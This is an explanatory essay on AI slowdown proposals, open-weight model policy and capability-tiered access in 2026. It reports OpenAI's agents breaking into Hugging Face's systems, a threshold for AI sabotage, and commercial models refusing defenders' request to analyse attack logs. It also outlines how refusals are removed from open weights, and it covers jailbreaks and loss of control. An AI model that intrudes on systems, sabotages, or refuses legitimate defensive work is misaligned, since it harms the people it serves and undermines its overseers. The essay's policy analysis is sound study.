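| Amodei's three steps | Progress beyond agreed limits, or without adequate safety work | Slower training, and existing products |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much better new model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days | Training, and other uses of the new model |
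| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Existing models, and smaller training runs |

Most present uses of AI would survive even the treaty, because a finished model keeps working after its developer stops training new ones. Programmers could still use existing models to write code, and doctors could use them to summarise notes. People would mainly lose what better models might have done for them, including any treatments those models would have helped to find. But the treaty's limit is strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. None of these proposals would do much about the harm people can already cause with existing models.

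### Rivals who keep going

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier, as Parekh noted in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express reported. He also said "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

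Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith argues that a race between two countries may be easier to stop than a race with those incentives. He imagines a country that expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

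Suppose this country assigns a value of 1 to a future in which the world survives and the country leads it. If its rival goes slowly, racing is worth 0.5 on average, while going slowly is worth 0.9 times the value of a world in which the two countries share power. Going slowly is therefore better if sharing power is worth at least 56% as much as leading. If the rival races, racing is better, because losing would bring both a higher risk and a worse world. Each country's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

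In a stag hunt, a country can start a race by assuming its rival will race. But the situation is a stag hunt only if both sides believe in the danger. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax estimates all three risks at near zero and will race whatever the rival does. Trump's refusal therefore matters more than an ordinary bargaining position would, because Chinese promises of restraint would not change his choice unless he also came to fear the technology.

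The United States could also slow down alone if its lead is long enough. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts Chinese models about seven months behind by public release date. The gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American work, for example by training on American models' answers. If US companies waited six more months to release each new model, Chinese companies would have about six fewer months of progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change. According to the article, limits on US computing power would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

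These estimates rest on little evidence about how much Chinese companies gain from copying. Delaying releases also wouldn't stop companies from building stronger models internally, which is the most dangerous part of the process. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

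Whether one country can slow down alone therefore depends on how long the slowdown needs to be. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any US lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research quickly and negotiate with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that even a US–China pact would need to bind other countries within a couple of years.

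Amodei wants to slow down while preserving the US lead through limits on chip exports and measures against copying and theft. The New Indian Express points to a possible flaw in this plan, using a mathematical model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the trailing country sprints to overtake it. In the model, the sprint stops when the trailing country becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, giving China evidence about accidents could do more for a slowdown than export controls, but it would do less to protect the US lead if China raced anyway.

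### Checking that others have stopped

Governments can only enforce limits on things that inspectors can detect. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The draft treaty would have governments locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect the places that use them. Outside monitored sites, it would ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

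Research is much harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers would have fewer chips to experiment on, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

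To be confident that no one was doing secret research, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He concludes that countries could probably enforce a pause for a few years, but perhaps not for decades. A few years would be enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but may be far too short for the treaty.

A limit on how fast AI improves itself is even harder to check. The New Indian Express notes that, from outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers pacing AI development to pausing it. Evaluators inside a company and inspectors with access to the chips could see more, but only in companies and countries that let them in.

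A Chinese inspector judging whether an American model was safe might have to see how it worked, and could then pass the methods to a secret Chinese project. Carlsmith thinks this risk could prevent rivals from agreeing on any system for approving new models. A ban with no approval process would require them to share fewer secrets, but it would give them no agreed way to resume development.

Like Bostrom, Carlsmith worries that progress could build up during a pause and then arrive faster than society can adapt. Repeated checkpoints would help, because society would face one step at a time. A fixed limit on training would not prevent the build-up, because better methods would keep making the models trained under it stronger. The treaty lets governments change its limits, and Carlsmith suggests tightening them as methods improve. But if the agreement collapsed, countries could immediately use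 whatever they had learned. He also suggests building approved data centres where other countries could easily attack them, so that countries would gain less by breaking the agreement. That might deter cheating, but it would also put a military threat behind the agreement.

### Who would control the brakes

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Within one country, an independent regulator can stop a dangerous project without owning any AI, just as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft without building one. No neutral body has that authority over the United States and China. Governments might therefore merge their work into a single project, or one country might use military superiority to impose restraint on other countries. Whoever controlled that project or military could gain far more power than any AI company has now.

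Restraint could also hand power to authoritarian countries if democracies slowed down and their rivals did not. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this tradeoff. An unrestrained race could also concentrate power, by giving its winner a decisive military advantage, so this danger alone does not rule out restraint. Carlsmith suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies whose powers expire on set dates. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they expect less than on the present course.

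The companies calling for a slowdown also have money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and The New Indian Express reported an expected value of more than $2 trillion. Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Rules can also protect established companies from new competitors, who may find it harder to pay for compliance.

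A financial motive doesn't make Amodei's warning false, and a slower pace would cost his company sales as well as protect it. But that motive is a good reason not to let the companies police themselves. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given the evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their trade secrets.

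Amodei partly answers Karpf in his November essay. He proposes a law that would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and would leave companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees about liability but wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause if every country took part. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so he would have to argue against it based on the benefits people would lose by waiting and his belief that developers can already build AI safely.

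## The case for publishing model weights

A plan to slow AI down could leave a few companies or governments in control of it. People who favour publishing model weights want to spread that control. They also argue that downloaded models bring benefits that hosted services cannot match, including some that make AI safer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the case, traces the benefits and the risks to the same properties, such as wider access and the developer's inability to monitor use.

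### What a downloaded model makes possible

A hospital that sends patient records to a hosted model has to trust the provider to protect them. If it has the weights, it can run the model on its own computers without an internet connection, and the records never leave the building. This is easiest with small models, some of which run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The largest models need more hardware than most hospitals have. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Loading it into memory would take about 20 Nvidia H100 chips, worth over $600,000 at 2025 prices.

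Most organisations would rent computers for a model of that size, so they would again have to trust an outside company, although they could choose which one. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November 2026 that Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved US providers that keep its data separate.

Customers can also change a downloaded model in ways that a provider might forbid or not support. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from the developer of Kimi K3. A university could do something similar for a language with too few speakers to attract a commercial provider, by training a model further on schoolbooks, radio transcripts and local news. It could also change how the model divides text into tokens, the fragments it processes.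 Models designed mainly for English often split other languages into many more tokens, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but they don't usually allow changes this deep. The university would still need enough text to train on, and many small languages have very little.

Open models are often cheaper too. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, according to a congressional investigation described in Uren's (2026) *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. Part of the reason is that any company with servers can offer a published model, whereas a company that sells a closed model has no competitor selling the same one. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, argues in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that competition among companies hosting open models pushes prices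 towards the cost of computing.

In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of American token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. OpenRouter's customers want to switch between models, so they may not be typical. Its figures also exclude companies that run models on their own machines.

Open models still cost money to train. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), investigating jointly with the House's committee on China, found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses, with support from state funds and subsidised computing. Some of the price difference therefore comes from subsidies, which could end and would not carry over to American open models.

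Research on how a model works often requires its weights. To learn why a model refuses some requests, for example, a researcher can record its internal calculations as it processes harmful and harmless requests, look for a consistent difference, then remove that difference and see whether the refusals stop. Researchers can't record or change those calculations through a service that returns only text. AI companies can do this research on their own closed models and invite outsiders to help, but they decide who takes part.

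The same experiment also shows how to remove a model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* reports that anyone can download from Hugging Face versions of leading Chinese models with refusals removed, and that security researchers can use them to find vulnerabilities without relying on a hosted model.

Outsiders can also audit a published model without its developer's permission. According to the Manhattan Institute, independent testers have found that Chinese open models are much easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and that several write less secure code depending on who the user is. Testers could have discovered much of this through an API, but the provider of a hosted model can block a tester's account or quietly change the model between tests. A tester with the weights can keep the exact file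 and repeat the tests years later.

Finally, published weights make users less dependent on one company. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* (July 2026). A business that had built a product on a downloaded model would not have lost the model this way. But the government also could not have withdrawn a downloaded model that really was dangerous.

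Users of open models can still come to depend on the developer for newer versions. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep the copies they already had, but those would gradually fall behind newer models.

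### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. Reuters reported that the testing firm Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

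Senior officials also discussed putting Chinese makers of open models on a trade blacklist and banning US cloud companies from doing business with them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* attributes these details to the New York Times, which also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House and lock in their market position.

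On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which more than 250 organisations eventually signed. The signatories cited lower cost, competition and control over data as benefits of open weights. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They did not mention China, although the restrictions under discussion were aimed at Chinese models.

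Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on, and smaller firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI specialise in hosting open models. DoorDash, a food delivery company that signed, had approved several families of Chinese models for its own use. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

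Google and OpenAI are harder to classify because both sell mostly closed models but signed the letter. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that they joined over the weekend after its release. Signing did not commit them to publishing anything. OpenAI told the New York Times that both open and closed models have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework rather than an argument against openness. Because there are financial interests on both sides, the letter's claims have to be judged on the evidence for them.

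The administration backed away from sanctions and bans for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights on Hugging Face on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). After that, a ban could have discouraged American companies from using the model but could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

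### Whether openness helps defenders

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models with similar abilities. They add that a wide community can find flaws and develop safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Their best example happened that same month. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. The models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models it could run itself, Axios reported. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the defenders could analyse and repair the damage only because they had open models. The foundation, which supports open-source software, signed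 the letter.

A provider could have prevented these false refusals by giving approved defenders access to a more permissive hosted model. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for access and may not want to send its logs to an outside provider. In this case, the provider might have been OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack.

Anthropic answered the letter on 27 July with a statement by Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, and that it would not stop an authoritarian government from secretly training a powerful model for its army or police. Amodei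 supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as limits on chip exports and copying, which are also part of his plan for a slowdown.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. On security, he disputed their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases.

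Amodei's example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. Defenders would then have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute vaccines or drugs, which Amodei thinks would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Giving both sides the same model would therefore not make them equal. With software, by contrast, a defender can sometimes use the model that found a flaw to write the fix, then send it to users within days.

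The letter is more cautious than Amodei's summary of it. The signatories wrote that AI safety "may depend on" letting more people test and strengthen models, and that defenders need comparable tools, which is different from saying that defenders gain more than attackers. But when a model has dangerous abilities, their opposition to restrictions requires something close to that stronger claim. If attackers gained much more from such a model than defenders, publishing it would make people less safe even if defenders had it too.

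Supporters of the letter made their own security case the same day. In a blog post launching an alliance for open security tools, Nvidia argued that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" and that defenders are slower when they cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own computers. The Linux Foundation, a founding partner in the alliance, argued that policymakers should distinguish between transparent, secure systems and opaque, unexamined ones, rather than between open and closed. These are reasonable answers on cybersecurity, but neither the foundation nor the letter discussed biology.

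The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, where anyone can read the code, find a mistake and suggest a fix. The comparison holds better for finding faults than for fixing them. A tester may discover that a model gives dangerous help, but nobody can find the cause by reading its weights line by line. Most software users also want the corrected version, but someone seeking dangerous help would rather keep the faulty model.

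Attackers have used open models too. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The Hugging Face and South Korean incidents show that both defenders and attackers benefit from open models, but not which side benefits more, or whether the South Korean attacker could have broken in by other means.

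### How the 2024 case has aged

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that this research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. NTIA reached a similar position in July 2024. Its report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommends that the government monitor open models and gather better evidence to guide any later action. The agency expected open models to benefit public bodies, charities, academics and independent developers who could not build such systems themselves.

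Events since then have supported much of the case for the benefits. Companies have built products on open models, and the House investigators found that price, performance and the ability to customise were driving demand. In one attack, defenders used open models after closed ones refused to help.

The risks have changed more. In 2024, organisations that sent comments to NTIA estimated that open models took anywhere from about six months to a year and a half to match closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Hedlin notes. These estimates measure different things, so the gap may have narrowed only modestly. But a model six months behind the leaders in 2026 can do far more damage than one six months behind in 2024, because the leaders have improved so much.

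NTIA had proposed treating the abilities of closed models as an early warning of what open models would probably be able to do within months or years. This pattern roughly held for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026. In September an American AI developer reported that a new open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete exploits at a comparable level. The House Homeland Security Committee repeats this finding without naming the developer, which may well compete with Zhipu. NIST, the US standards agency, separately judged the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks, but that ranking does not show that it equals Mythos Preview.

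The early warning therefore gave governments about five months' notice. A government can use that time to help defenders prepare, but it can prevent publication only by acting before the weights are released. The thin evidence of 2024 was a good reason not to restrict that year's models, but it is a much weaker reason not to restrict models that can build working exploits on their own.

### Washington's policy since August

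On 4 August 2026, White House officials told AI companies how the government would test advanced models before release. The tests are voluntary and cover closed American models with leading abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, described an exemption for Chinese open models, and Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) described one for American open models. Both accounts are consistent with a programme limited to closed American models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that an open model might still face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

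The exemption was a defeat for Amodei, who wants both open and closed models tested. Its practical effect is uncertain, since a Chinese company would have had little reason to volunteer for review anyway. It matters more for American developers such as Nvidia, which can publish a model without the government review that companies selling closed models feel pressure to accept.

In early September, lawmakers advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The bill would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article accuses the bill's supporters of double standards. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in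 both houses in November, but it is not yet clear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Since October, the pressure has been on Chinese models rather than on open weights in general. That month the government made public an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. In November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, though Hindustan Times reported that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. On 20 November the chairmen of the two House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in all federal systems and contract work. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also proposed a national programme to develop American open models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models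 for training. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told lawmakers in a private House session on 1 December that researchers can use open models to evaluate AI systems and their safety, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026). The White House had repeated its "strong support" for open weights on 24 November, a day after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang following a scandal. President Trump and Vice President Vance had intervened on his behalf, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, The Straits Times).

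In his written statement, Huang also accepted that both open and closed models need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". This brings him closer to Amodei, though he did not call for mandatory tests as Amodei did. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American AI companies an exemption from competition law, which they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute concedes that few models may meet both requirements.

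## The case for access that tightens as capability rises

Huang and Amodei both accept that capable models need testing, but a test is useful only if someone has decided which results should change the release. Advocates of tiered access want to make that decision in advance. They would let developers publish weak models freely, but would test strong ones and restrict only those that reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards or access limits apply.

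Supporters of access that tightens as capability rises argue that most of AI's benefits and its worst dangers come from different models. A small model that summarises patient records on a hospital's own computers can't help anyone design a new virus, so restricting it would hurt patients without making anyone safer. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, because the ones that could help attackers most could also help defenders and medical researchers most.

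### From test to decision

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and sets four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filter requests and answers, vet users who need exemptions, protect the weights |
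| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on detection |
| Sabotage by the AI itself | Misuse its access to sensitive systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Greatly strengthen security, log all critical development work, obtain outside review |

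For the last threshold, Anthropic counts the pace as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. In its example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9).

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its experts test what the models can do, describe the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. They must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. After other staff have criticised the draft, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed with development and deployment. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

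OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. Both need adequate safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do harm before any customer uses it.

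### One model for different customers

In September 2026 Anthropic offered the same model as two products with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 is for trusted customers. Anthropic's policy allows it to exempt trusted users from its classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan requests and answers for danger. According to an October 2024 entry in the policy's online history (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned to choose these users by considering how trustworthy an applicant was overall and how beneficial the intended use would be. A university vaccine laboratory would probably do well on both counts, but a self-employed researcher with an equally good project might find it harder to prove trustworthiness.

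OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

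Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. The version for paying users and API customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. In November OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Cyber its Critical rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

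| Product | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General customers | Ordinary work, under the stricter safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Customers Anthropic trusts | Some work that Fable 5.1 would block |
| GPT-6 Astra, general version | Paying ChatGPT users and API customers | Ordinary work, but not advanced cyber tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber functions | A small group of testers | Advanced cyber tasks |
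| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, then the whole tier | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |

OpenAI's highest danger rating therefore limited what most customers could do with Astra but didn't keep it from the public. These limits preserve most of the model's ordinary benefits as long as the safeguards hold. If someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards, ordinary customers may get some of the abilities meant for testers. The company can then repair the safeguards or block the users.

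### When nobody can recall the weights

A developer cannot do either of those things once a model's weights are public. In November 2026, Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, published a way of adapting thresholds to open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, assess risk along four dimensions:

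- **Deployment environment:** where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model.
- **Enabling capability:** which harmful tasks the model makes possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model might be acceptable only after banks and hospitals have improved their defences. But published weights reach every country at once, including some that are much less prepared than others, so a cautious developer would have to set the threshold based on the least prepared countries.

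Tse and colleagues give several reasons for setting lower thresholds for open models. The developer can't control where people use the model or exclude dangerous users. Most people couldn't remove the safeguards from a very large model, but a professional team could do it once and publish the altered version for everyone. Testers therefore need to measure what a well-funded group could get out of the weights after further training, whereas they can judge a hosted model with its safeguards in place.

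An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a hosted model's safeguards block 95 of every 100 attempts at a harmful task, and the model succeeds in 60% of the attempts that get through. Three attempts in 100 then succeed. An open model without safeguards would do as much harm if it succeeded in only 3% of attempts, and more if publication attracted more attackers.

The framework places each model in one of three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model but have to delay publishing those of a red-zone model. The yellow zone is for models whose risk is tolerable with precautions. This zone changes most for open models, because developers can't enforce the usual precautions for a hosted model (checking customers, filtering requests and monitoring use) once the weights are published. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers either offer a yellow-zone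 model as a hosted service while they evaluate whether to publish it, or give the weights only to approved users.

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more users got access, including through an API. Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners time to find problems, but publishing the weights was as irreversible as it would have been at the start.

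The amount of testing also depends on how a model compares with the leading closed models. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. This keeps the burden on small developers low. But the standard shifts as the leading models improve, so a model that gets light checks today may be more dangerous than one that needed an outside audit two years ago. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk add up, and ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

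The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control over AI systems and risks to society as a whole, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes either worse. That seems too reassuring about loss of control. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved in 2026, the company paused training and cut its models off from the internet, which no developer could do for thousands of private copies of a published model. The framework also leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm. Because it relies on an overall judgment rather than numerical limits, two developers could reach different decisions about the same model.

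An earlier proposal, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), would give that judgment to outsiders. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with experts in fields such as chemical weapons. Open release would remain appropriate for most models. Above a threshold, verified researchers could apply to download models with clear scientific value, much as they apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could use a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving its weights.

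The sandbox is safer because the developer can still withdraw access, whereas a researcher who has downloaded the weights can pass them on. But a sandbox lacks some benefits of open weights, such as independence from the developer. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them.

They want common standards because developers make very different decisions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published its open model R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so they don't show that R1 was equally dangerous. But if it was, Anthropic's caution protected people only from Opus 4.

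### Aircraft, drugs and the "DMV for AI"

A government could impose the same thresholds on every developer in its country. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. His model for a regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

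Under his plan, every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need independent tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for a public agency or for government-authorised private organisations. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

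Amodei previously supported only transparency rules. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview showed that the dangers had become clear enough for binding rules.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that this would create a "DMV for AI", meaning that developers would have to wait for permission from a slow bureaucracy. The DMV, or department of motor vehicles, is the state office where Americans get their driving licences, and it is notorious for long queues.

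Amodei's own essay partly supports that worry. He complains that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and fears that regulators will be overwhelmed when AI helps design more drugs. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading US AI companies are often only a few months apart. If a review took six months, a model could lose its lead before anyone was allowed to use it.

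Amodei's regulator would test only the largest models, far fewer than the millions of drivers a DMV tests, so the queue would be short at first. But a threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps halving every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, then after two years a model trained with an eighth of the original threshold could match the weakest model that had needed a test. The government would then have to lower the threshold and test more companies' models, or let dangerous ones through untested.

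Amodei also wants to limit the power to block models to his four risks and protect companies from political favouritism. The government can already withdraw a model, as it did with Fable and Mythos in June. A law like Amodei's could make its decisions more predictable as well as more frequent.

### Who sets the thresholds

Without such a law, the company that wants to sell a model also decides how dangerous it must be before restrictions apply. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In April it clarified what counts as doubling the pace of AI research, and in May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to both thresholds since the previous report. Such changes can correct mistakes, and Anthropic records them publicly. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold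 to correct a mistake or to avoid restrictions on its next model.

OpenAI defined its Critical level long before it had settled how to handle a model that reached it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI was willing to pay for more safety, since its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, but it was writing the rules while it had a strong commercial reason to release the model they would apply to.

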